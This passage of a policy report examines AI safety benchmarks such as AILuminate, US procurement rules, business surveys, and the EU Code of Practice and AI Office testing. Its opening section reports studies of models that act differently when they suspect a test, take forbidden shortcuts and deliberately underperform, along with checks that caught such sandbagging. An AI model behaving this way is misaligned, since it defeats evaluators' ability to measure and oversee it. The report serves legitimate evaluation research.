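*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests for agents and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. Models that often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

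An informal experiment on Claude, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), had a different result. peralice added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the difference between the two models is real, a shared test could rank them wrongly even with identical prompts and graders.

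In-house tests have the same problem, and some are probably more exposed to it. A honeypot works only if the model believes the temptation is real, whereas a chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a bomb whether or not it suspects a test. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that models that suspect a test may distort the company's risk assessments. Government testers face the problem too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute, alongside its tests for sabotage, now studies whether models can distinguish tests from real use.

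Developers can make tests more realistic by drawing on real use. OpenAI can build tests from real conversations with the users' identities removed. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. MLCommons lacks such records. It keeps its official prompts secret, but a model can still detect that a question looks like a test.

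Outside testers can look for suspicious patterns of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious on all or some of a test's questions. One check flagged answers that didn't fit a model's overall ability, and another compared that ability with earlier results. Together they caught 94% to 97% of the altered runs. A model trained to evade the checks might be much harder to catch.

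### Whether poor quality explains low uptake

These weaknesses are real, but they do not convincingly explain why developers report so few shared safety results. Developers regularly publish scores on capability tests with known flaws. MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam have mean BenchRisk scores between 31 and 43, and all four score very low for longevity. AILuminate's 74 would still be higher than all four means even if the overlap between the two teams had inflated it by 20 points. Yet in Stanford HAI's comparison of seven models, developers reported more than half of the possible capability results and hardly any of the safety results.

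Developers seem to choose safety tests more for their familiarity than for their quality. TruthfulQA and BBQ, the most popular open safety datasets in the 2024 review, both score 0 for longevity.

Commercial incentives explain the pattern better than measurement problems do. Developers may reasonably hold safety tests to a higher standard than mathematics tests, because an undeserved Fair for safety could drive customers away, while an inflated mathematics score is good advertising. But this is mainly a reason to avoid publishing bad grades, and a developer with a Very Good has much less to fear from the margin of error.

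Measurement problems give buyers and regulators a better reason to hesitate, because they might have to reject a product over its grade. Scope also matters for regulators, because AILuminate's hazards do not closely match the EU's categories of systemic risk. A buyer setting a minimum grade in a contract would do better to use the overall grade, which is more stable than the grades for individual hazards.

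## What buyers ask for in contracts, guidance and surveys

Some US federal rules for buying AI call for evidence of testing from vendors. Neither the current federal rules on language models nor a draft federal contract clause for AI systems requires an AILuminate grade or a result on any other named safety benchmark. An agency could still ask for a grade in an individual tender, and other governments' guidance could mention one. Singapore would be a good place to check, because its AI Verify Foundation helped to design AILuminate.

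### US federal purchasing rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its most detailed testing requirements were in *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), a memo it has since replaced. When agencies ran independent tests of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, they had to choose the data themselves. Where practicable, the data had to resemble what the system would process in use and be inaccessible to the vendor. Contracts had to allow enough access and time for tests in real-world conditions, or the vendor could run such tests and hand over the results and the benchmarks it had used.

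For general-purpose generative AI bought for use across an agency, OMB also required vendors to document their tests, the results of any red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and what they had done about any problems. It encouraged agencies to ask these vendors for evidence on nine kinds of risk. Six overlap at least partly with AILuminate's hazards: weapons of mass destruction, dangerous or violent advice, privacy, intellectual property, obscene or abusive content, and toxicity and bias. The other three were false content, breaches of information security, and problems in how people use and relate to AI.

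An AILuminate report would therefore have supplied some of the evidence OMB wanted. But OMB could hardly have asked for one by name, because it issued the memo in September 2024 and the first AILuminate grades came out that December.

OMB did name shared tests for face recognition. It told agencies to seek contract terms under which vendors would submit their systems to two NIST evaluations, where practicable. The first would test the algorithm in a laboratory, and the second would test the working system in near-operational conditions. This is the closest federal precedent for a required AILuminate grade. It was probably an easier case, because a government agency runs the evaluations and matching faces is a much narrower task than answering any question a user might type.

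The memo that replaced it, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), puts more emphasis on trying out the product. Where practicable, agencies should seek detailed demonstrations and tests in scenarios close to the intended use, including the specific features of their own networks. OMB also strongly encourages agencies to define the results they need, check vendors' claims before awarding a contract, and monitor performance afterwards. A shared benchmark could help agencies check vendors' claims, but it can't reproduce an agency's network.

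The same memo directs the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, to build an online collection of advice on buying AI. The collection may include standard contract clauses. Only executive branch agencies can see it, so a standard clause requiring a benchmark result could exist without the public knowing.

OMB added rules for language models in December 2025, to carry out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contracts to address two principles: models should be truthful, and they should be politically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for four things:

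- an acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and for benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. OMB doesn't name any benchmark or set a minimum score, but it lets agencies use the answers to compare bids if the tender lists them among its criteria. An agency could therefore favor vendors that report shared benchmarks. However, the memo is mainly about truthfulness and political neutrality, which AILuminate does not measure.

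The request for model cards gives developers a commercial reason to publish them, but developers still decide what the cards include. As the AI Index comparison showed, they report few results on shared safety tests, so an agency that asks only for the card will usually get little it can compare. Agencies also often buy models through resellers, which makes this harder because, as OMB acknowledges, the information available then depends on the original developer's willingness to help.

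Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Having an outside organisation run the tests would address the first criticism. AILuminate's official test is one candidate, but it would need to cover bias and accuracy to serve the memo's purpose.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its contracting officers, including those at the National Nuclear Security Administration. OMB's memo lapses in December 2027 unless the director extends it, so a benchmark required in federal purchasing only through this memo might not last long.

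### The government's own benchmarks

*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause that GSA proposed in March, would let the government run automated tests on AI products at any time "using its own benchmarks". The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, among other things. Vendors would have to provide the tools for these tests, and the government could suspend use of a system until the vendor had dealt with any performance problems.

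The tests would apply to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The results would be more useful to an agency than a grade for the standard product, because the agency's own settings and filters may change how the system responds, as a filter did for Mistral's models on AILuminate.

GSA would not have to show vendors its test data or methods. This secrecy, like MLCommons' hidden prompts, would make it harder to train for the test. But MLCommons publishes the resulting grades for named systems, while the draft clause does not require publication of anything. Other buyers might therefore learn nothing from the government's tests, and two agencies using different benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. OMB's 2024 memo was more open, ruling out contracts that would prevent agencies from disclosing their methods and results.

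One of GSA's terms could conflict with a good AILuminate grade. Under this term, the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, though the vendor would not have to retrain the model. AILuminate does not penalise excessive caution, so a model with an excellent grade might refuse legitimate work for an agency that studies weapons or extremist propaganda. Such an agency could treat the grade as a reason to ask more questions before buying.

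The draft clause also calls for system documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework describes how an organisation should identify and manage risks, and a vendor could follow it without running any shared benchmark.

| Federal text | Status | Evidence or tests | Shared benchmark named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo, September 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 | Tests on the agency's own data; red-teaming results for general-purpose generative AI | NIST's evaluations, for face recognition only |
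| OMB memo, April 2025 | In force | Demonstrations and tests close to real use | None in its advice on market research |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | In force until December 2027 unless extended | Model, system or data cards; optional bias results and benchmark scores | None |
| GSA clause, 2026 | Draft | The government's own benchmarks, run on the configured system | None |

In all four texts, the government either relies on the vendor's documents or tests the product itself. A grade from an independent consortium would be easier to compare than a model card and cheaper for an agency than building its own test.

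### What influences private companies

Most contracts between companies are private, so surveys are the main source on what business buyers want. In 2024 and 2025, Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders across industries in several regions, not including China. They asked respondents which regulations and frameworks influenced their organisation's decisions on responsible AI, and allowed more than one answer.

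| Influence | Share of respondents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% |
| US executive order on AI | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 12% |
| Other | 4% |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It covers things such as who is responsible for a system and how the organisation handles its risks, but it does not set a minimum test score. A company could meet the standard and still sell a chatbot that would be rated Poor on AILuminate. MLCommons similarly argues that such standards lack the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable.

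The 36% and 33% therefore measure interest in managing AI risk, not demand for shared benchmarks. They can't show a trend, because both survey options were new in 2025. They also don't show what respondents require of suppliers, since a company may follow ISO/IEC 42001 internally and never mention it in a contract.

AILuminate was not among the options. Even if everyone who chose "Other" had meant AILuminate, its share would have been only 4%. Actual use could be higher, because the question was about regulations and frameworks, and a respondent who used a benchmark to choose a chatbot might not have thought to mention it.

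The same survey suggests a reason for low demand. The risks that most concern businesses are largely outside AILuminate's scope.

| Risk | Share of businesses that consider it relevant | How AILuminate treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | Graders do not check whether advice is true |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | The safety test does not examine the security of the product |
| Personal privacy | 54% | Covers replies about people, but not how a vendor handles customers' data |
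| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | One of the twelve hazard categories |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | Outside the scope, because the test covers only chat |
| Physical safety | 7% | Five of the twelve hazard categories concern physical hazards |

The survey's risk categories don't exactly match the hazards AILuminate covers. Respondents may have associated physical safety with machinery, while AILuminate tests whether a chatbot would help someone commit a violent crime. A harmful reply could also damage a company's reputation, a risk that 37% of respondents considered relevant. Still, a purchasing manager who worries mostly about wrong answers and cyberattacks has little reason to ask for an AILuminate grade first.

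Scope is probably only part of the explanation. In the same survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, and 48% named limited resources or budgets. These companies may not know that shared safety benchmarks exist. They would also gain the most from a simple grade, because they can't easily design their own tests.

### Banks and buyers of AI agents

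MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) reports that AI vendors cite their own evaluations, each bank designs its own tests, and risk managers and auditors have little they can compare across firms. Banks might have been expected to use shared benchmarks early, because they already have staff and procedures for checking suppliers. The response is a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which had asked for comments on how financial firms should adopt AI.

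MLCommons makes the kind of benchmark it recommends, so it isn't neutral. But its account is credible partly because it admits that AI standards and certification have had little influence in finance so far. It blames high start-up costs and doubts about whether regulators will recognise the results. MLCommons also notes in the letter that the US Federal Reserve left generative AI and AI agents out of its revised guidance on model risk in April 2026. Banks therefore can't cite that guidance as a reason to demand a particular test.

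MLCommons has set up a financial services working group to fill this gap. Several banks take part, and one of its chairs is Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The group is developing benchmarks for AI agents instead of promoting the existing chat test. The banks' participation shows that some potential buyers want common evidence, but not that any of them requires an AILuminate grade today.

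Banks also have other schemes to choose from. The Responsible AI Institute runs TrustX for Finance, whose programme chair is NatWest's head of responsible AI. TrustX classifies the risks of an AI system along twelve dimensions and produces evidence documents for banks to use. If each bank picks a different scheme, vendors will face several sets of questions and banks will still have trouble comparing the answers.

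For AI agents, a certification standard called AIUC-1 seems to have attracted more companies. KPMG says it is the first Big Four accounting firm to have an AI capability certified under the standard. It lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified organisations, and mentions a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large US companies. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, says KPMG's agent went through independent adversarial testing.

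These claims come from a certified company and its certifier, both of which benefit if the standard looks popular. They also concern sellers more than buyers. Harvey and Cursor sell AI products, so their certificates show that they expected certification to be worth the effort. Customers may have asked for it, but KPMG gives no example of one that refused to buy without a certificate. The 250 security leaders are closer to being buyers, but joining a consortium that shapes a standard does not commit them to requiring it.

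KPMG backs MLCommons' new assurance programme, but it used AIUC-1 to get an outside certificate for its own agent. AILuminate could not have provided one because its safety test does not cover agents. For companies that now mostly buy and sell agents, this limit may matter more than any weakness in AILuminate's grading.

### MLCommons' Global Assurance Program

MLCommons has tried to make its benchmarks more useful to buyers. In February 2026, it announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons planned three parts:

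- **Testing as a service.** Developers would use private benchmarks during development, with practice tests to guide improvements and official tests to produce verified results.
- **A risk label.** MLCommons would turn the results into a simple label for managers and purchasing staff without technical training.
- **A global framework.** Partners would adapt the benchmarks to other regions, languages and industries.

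The four backers named in the announcement have different interests in the programme. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, so a recognised label could help them reassure customers. KPMG advises companies on risk and could use the results in that work. None of the four joined mainly as a buyer looking for a safe chatbot, although all presumably buy AI.

MLCommons invited organisations to start referring to its benchmarks and risk labels when assessing vendors, although at the time it still described the label as something the programme aimed to create. Buyers could refer to the existing grades, but the newest system with a published, named grade dated from 2024.

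There is little public evidence that MLCommons has delivered the label or the testing service since then. Neither appeared on its AILuminate overview in May 2026 or on its main benchmark page in June. In mid-September, the MLCommons website menu had entries for agents, multimodal tests and financial services, but none for the label or the programme. There is also no mention of a label for risk managers in the July letter to the Financial Stability Board, which would have been a natural place to promote one.

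This evidence is limited because MLCommons could be testing systems privately for paying customers or preparing a launch without listing either on its website menu. Seven months is also a short time to build a certification scheme. But a label influences purchases only if buyers can see it, so a private trial would not yet count as adoption by buyers.

The most visible progress has been toward the third part, adapting benchmarks to particular industries. The financial services group is an example, though MLCommons has not presented it as a product of the programme.

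### One label for many products

MLCommons compares its plans with crash tests for cars. It credits these tests with raising the share of cars with five-star safety ratings in one large market from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. Car buyers could compare the stars without understanding the engineering, and manufacturers had a reason to improve.

The comparison supports a common label in one respect, since a rating can change an industry without a law that requires it if customers see the rating and care about it. The 86% figure is weaker evidence that ratings caused the improvement, because car technology and safety law also changed over those decades. Crash tests also had the advantage that two customers who buy the same model of car get nearly the same structure and airbags, while two companies that buy the same language model may add different instructions, data,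 filters and tools.

The main objection to a general safety score is that it does not cover the risks of a particular use. Suppose a hospital turns a chatbot with a Very Good grade into an assistant that books appointments and answers questions about medicines. The grade suggests that the original chatbot rarely helps people commit crimes, but it does not show whether the assistant gives the right dose, keeps patients' records private or books the right appointment. The hospital has to test those things itself or find someone who can.

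MLCommons largely accepts this objection for agents. In its letter to the Financial Stability Board, it argues that useful assurance must apply to a defined setting, a list of permitted and prohibited actions, and the institution's own controls, rather than be a "single, unbounded claim" that a system is safe. MLCommons took the same approach in December 2025 with a prototype, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, which rates how reliably a product performs a specific task. A product moves up the ladder by meeting a series of requirements, such as staying within the boundaries set for it.

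A ladder of this kind would suit the hospital much better than a general grade, but it would cost more because someone has to write separate tests for booking appointments, processing insurance claims and other tasks. Narrower tests also cover fewer products, which leaves less to compare. In the extreme case, each buyer has a test that fits its needs perfectly but covers only one product, which is close to what banks have now.

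The case for a general label is strongest for buyers who use a chatbot with few changes, such as a small company that gives its staff a standard assistant. It probably can't write 12,000 test prompts or train a panel of graders, and a label would at least help it avoid the worst products. Larger buyers could use the label to draw up a shortlist and then test those products in their own setting. OMB recommended this order for face recognition in 2024, with a laboratory test followed by an operational one. A label is therefore still worth having, though the objection about configured products is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

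For either use, the label would have to identify the exact system tested and expire after a fixed time. MLCommons recommends in its letter that assurance documents state the system version and how long the result is valid. GSA's draft clause would require vendors to report any change that materially weakens a system's safeguards within seven days of identifying it. Vendors would also have to make reasonable efforts to give agencies at least 30 days to evaluate a major new version before it replaces the old one. A label that MLCommons renewed once a year would not reflect many such changes.

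Buyers and developers each have a reason to wait for the other. A buyer that required an AILuminate grade today would exclude nearly every product, because almost none has a published one. Developers have little reason to seek a grade that customers don't request. A large buyer could change this by giving extra credit for a recent grade without requiring one. Under OMB's current rules, a federal agency could do something similar with benchmark scores for bias or accuracy. MLCommons could also act first by publishing grades for current models.

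## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Office

The EU's Code of Practice does not require developers to use AILuminate or any other named benchmark. The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with advanced capabilities. Because of this requirement, the EU is an obvious candidate to break the deadlock between buyers and developers, which a regulator could do by making every developer take the same test.

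The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the testing rules in a 40-page chapter on safety and security. A search of the final text for AILuminate, MLCommons and other benchmark names found no matches. The word "benchmarks" occurs in only two provisions. One lists benchmarks among eight examples of evaluation methods, and the other lets a developer use benchmark scores to argue that a new model is no riskier than an older one. The chapter also mentions "public leaderboards" as one way to monitor a model after release.

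The Code of Practice cites a RAND report on securing model weights as an example of relevant guidance, and it could have cited a safety benchmark in the same way.

Even if the Code had named a benchmark, not every developer would have had to use it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Developers that sign it get less administrative work and more legal certainty, but others may prove that they comply with the AI Act in their own way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory complies with the Act.

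### What signatories must test and report

Signatories must assess four systemic risks for every model the chapter covers: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks the model might pose. They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and may do so only if they judge the risks acceptable.

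The evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and meet three standards of rigour. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate in the test setting, for instance because the sample is large and the model has not trained on the questions. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

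Testers also have to bring out the model's full capabilities. They must match the skill of the attackers who might misuse it and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days for testing appropriate for most risks and methods.

Signatories must usually have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own evaluations. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as an earlier model whose risks were acceptable, or if they searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

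Signatories report the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Their Model Report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the tests, methods and scoring
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from the external evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality

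The AI Office normally gets this report by the day the model is released, with only the redactions that national security law requires. Signatories must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The report must compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with human results. It does not have to compare them with a competitor's scores.

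### State-of-the-art methods and named tests

A duty to use state-of-the-art methods is harder to check than a duty to run a named test, because the developer chooses the test and the AI Office must judge whether the choice was good enough. With a named test, the AI Office only needs to check whether the developer has a result.

In a hypothetical example, one developer measures whether its model helps novices plan a laboratory procedure, while another tests its model on difficult questions written by virologists. Both evaluations could satisfy the Code if they are rigorous. The AI Office could assess each model's risk but could not tell from the two scores which model is more dangerous.

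The Code's definitions also create a difficulty for shared benchmarks. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". Read literally, these definitions mean that a benchmark adopted by every leading developer would be best practice and signatories would have to do better, so wide adoption alone would not make AILuminate sufficient.

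The flexible rule is well justified, because a test named in July 2025 might be too easy by now or might miss abilities that models have gained since, and changing an official text takes time. But the rule also leaves developers with most of the control over how they present their own safety. A small common test alongside each developer's own evaluations would have given the AI Office some comparable results without limiting anyone's research.

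The drafts moved away from fixed measures and from testing by the regulator. The first draft gave the AI Office as an example of who might test models before release, according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final chapter requires external evaluators but does not give the AI Office that role. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators (KPIs, or measurable targets) and said stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. KPIs would have been a natural place to name a test or set a minimum score. The third draft strengthened the reporting duties instead.

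The status of benchmarks themselves changed little after the third draft, which already listed them alongside question sets, red-teaming and simulations and included the three standards of rigour.

### Where AILuminate could fit

A shared benchmark can count as part of a signatory's evaluations if it is relevant to a systemic risk and meets the Code's standards of rigour. The relevance condition is difficult for AILuminate to meet, because only one of its twelve hazard categories closely matches any of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

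| Systemic risk in the Code | Closest AILuminate hazard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Indiscriminate weapons | Tests whether a chatbot refuses to help, not how much it could help an expert |
| Loss of control | None | AILuminate does not test agents or resistance to shutdown |
| Cyber offence | Non-violent crimes, at most | No test of finding or exploiting software flaws |
| Harmful manipulation | None; a few hazards, such as defamation, touch on it | The Code stresses manipulation over many turns, and AILuminate has one prompt and one reply |

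The Code includes several of the other hazards in a longer list of examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks. The list includes privacy, child sexual abuse material, and illegal, violent or hateful content. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Hate speech will often not meet the first condition, because much weaker models can also write it.

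AILuminate fits most easily among the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run at intervals throughout a model's life. These can be automated and don't have to meet the full standards of rigour. A developer could run the practice test after each round of training and investigate any rise in the share of violating replies in the weapons category. That category could also provide some evidence on whether safeguards work, but the Code requires tests under adversarial pressure, and MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark is better suited to those.

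AILuminate is much less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. Testers often measure these with "helpful-only" models, which would probably be graded Poor regardless of how much accurate information about nerve agents they could provide.

For the same reason, AILuminate does not suit the provision under which benchmark scores most clearly affect a signatory's duties. For a given risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer then does not need external evaluators for that risk. Lower scores help because these benchmarks measure capability. The developer must know the reference model's architecture and safeguards in detail, so it will usually use one of its own models, and the provision therefore does little to encourage comparisons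 between companies.

MLCommons' secrecy also causes a practical problem, because a signatory must give the AI Office five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but developers are not supposed to see AILuminate's official prompts. MLCommons could solve this by sending samples directly to the AI Office. The Code allows external evaluators to report directly on the access they had, and it counts secure release of test data to the AI Office as evidence of reproducibility.

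The AI Office might receive results from AILuminate practice runs, even though MLCommons doesn't let developers publish them. If a practice run produces results relevant to weapons risk, the duty to report all relevant results would seem to cover them. The AI Office could therefore hold AILuminate results that buyers and researchers can't see.

### How far popular benchmarks cover the Code's risks

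Like AILuminate, some other benchmarks match the Code poorly. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies, and found that the questions barely cover several of the most serious risks.

They first searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks these companies used. From these they chose MMLU, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, BBQ and TruthfulQA, and added Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a newer test. They left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety. The sample did not include AILuminate.

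Experts then labelled 597 of the questions by hand, marking which of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies each one tested. Prandi and colleagues tried three language models on the same questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts. Its agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini then labelled all 194,955 questions.

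Prandi and colleagues found that, on average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. They also added up the labels relevant to each of the four systemic risks.

| Systemic risk | Labels counted | As a share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
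|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% for manipulation greatly overstates how much the benchmarks test for it. The figure consists mostly of labels for hallucination and bias, and a question with two labels counts twice. Most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, where a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination, although such an error is not manipulation. Questions that directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception make up only 0.3% of the total.

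The low figures are more reliable, because even a fairly large labelling error would not turn 17 questions into thorough coverage. But they describe only these six benchmarks, most of which were not designed to test for weapons or cyberattack risks. The sample includes no specialised tests of those risks, although the company documents showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used biology tests from SecureBio. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but argue that these do not provide standardised, public evidence.

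Adding AILuminate would have raised the CBRN count considerably but left the loss-of-control counts at zero. If its categories are equal in size, even the openly available part of its practice set should contain about 100 prompts on indiscriminate weapons. However, these prompts test whether a model refuses, while the study's CBRN category covers what a model knows and can do.

The study's categories also differ slightly from those in the final Code, which lists 14 capabilities and ten tendencies. The study omits one capability, the potential to cause serious and lasting violations of fundamental rights, and merges two kinds of misalignment into one. Neither difference affects the main result.

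Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot supply enough evidence of compliance, and warn regulators against relying on them too heavily. They also propose a new benchmark based on the Code's categories. A developer that reports only general benchmarks would have little evidence to give the AI Office on three of the four risks, so in-house and specialised tests will remain necessary regardless of what happens to AILuminate.

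### Benchmarks in the AI Act

In the AI Act itself, benchmarks matter mainly for deciding which models face the stricter rules. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) summarises the two routes in Article 51. A model counts as having systemic risk if appropriate technical tools and methods show that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex that include benchmarks and evaluations. Article 55 then requires the developer to put the model through rigorous scrutiny. The paper's summary of these provisions mentions no particular benchmark.

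In the study, written for the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's scientific service), Vanschoren proposes a larger role for safety benchmarks. Regulators would first screen all general-purpose models with fairly cheap tests of capability, plus some tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a threshold, or meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive safety tests. A model could fall under the stricter rules partly because it had shown harmful tendencies.

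The study describes AILuminate as one of three general, open frameworks for safety evaluation, alongside Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI's evaluation harness. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of AILuminate's prompts. The study finds that AILuminate does not cover all potential harms, and that the Code puts more weight on security and misuse than most safety research does.

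The proposal would give a safety benchmark legal consequences, but it has two weaknesses. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a weak model that often gives harmful replies may not be classed as having systemic risk, however badly it scores. A developer could also try to avoid that classification by making its model refuse more requests, which AILuminate would not penalise. Vanschoren does recommend measures against gaming and wants an expert group to keep the tests up to date.

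The study is not EU policy, and it carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Vanschoren worked from the third draft of the Code. Vanschoren also thanks Peter Mattson, one of AILuminate's chairs, for discussions, so the study is not a fully independent opinion on the benchmark.

The AILuminate technical paper lists an author affiliated with the AI Office. This is good evidence that someone at the office took part in the work, but it doesn't show that the office endorses the benchmark, because an affiliation only identifies an author's employer. To endorse AILuminate, the AI Office would have to recommend it in guidance, accept it as evidence of compliance or ask developers for a grade. The final Code, published months after the paper, does none of these things.

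### The AI Office's own tests

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, getting access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. All fifteen systems on the English AILuminate list are in this older group, so the AI Office can't use the named grades when dealing with the newer models it can already act against.

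The AI Office is paying for its own tests. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice calls for workshops to model each risk and set thresholds, and for new evaluation tools "private to the Commission".

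The lot on cyberattacks went to a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini, with the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. Capgemini (2026) announced on 5 November that the group would model new cyber risks, develop evaluation tools, design technical methods for checking compliance and assess models on request. Woollacott (2026) reports that the consortium also aims to standardise adversarial testing and the evaluation of offensive cyber capabilities.

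Woollacott also suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory audits before the most capable models enter the EU market. Capgemini's announcement contains no such plan. Under the Code, developers still decide themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, so mandatory audits by the regulator would be a major change.

FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, leads a second consortium, which works on CBRN risks. Its members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI (SecureBio, 2026). According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will provide the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks for specific risk scenarios and assessments of frontier models.

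If the AI Office runs the same private tests on several developers' models, it will effectively have a shared safety benchmark, and unlike MLCommons, it can demand access to the models. The tests could also focus on the risks covered by the Code. But buyers will benefit only if the AI Office publishes the results, and the tender's emphasis on private tools makes publication uncertain. Developers would have little reason to expect that an AILuminate grade could replace the official tests.

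The AI Office is also trying to set common standards for the people who do the testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop at which the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces another workshop, in January 2027, on embedded evaluators, like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The questions for discussion are who should be allowed to evaluate, what access they need and what they may publish.

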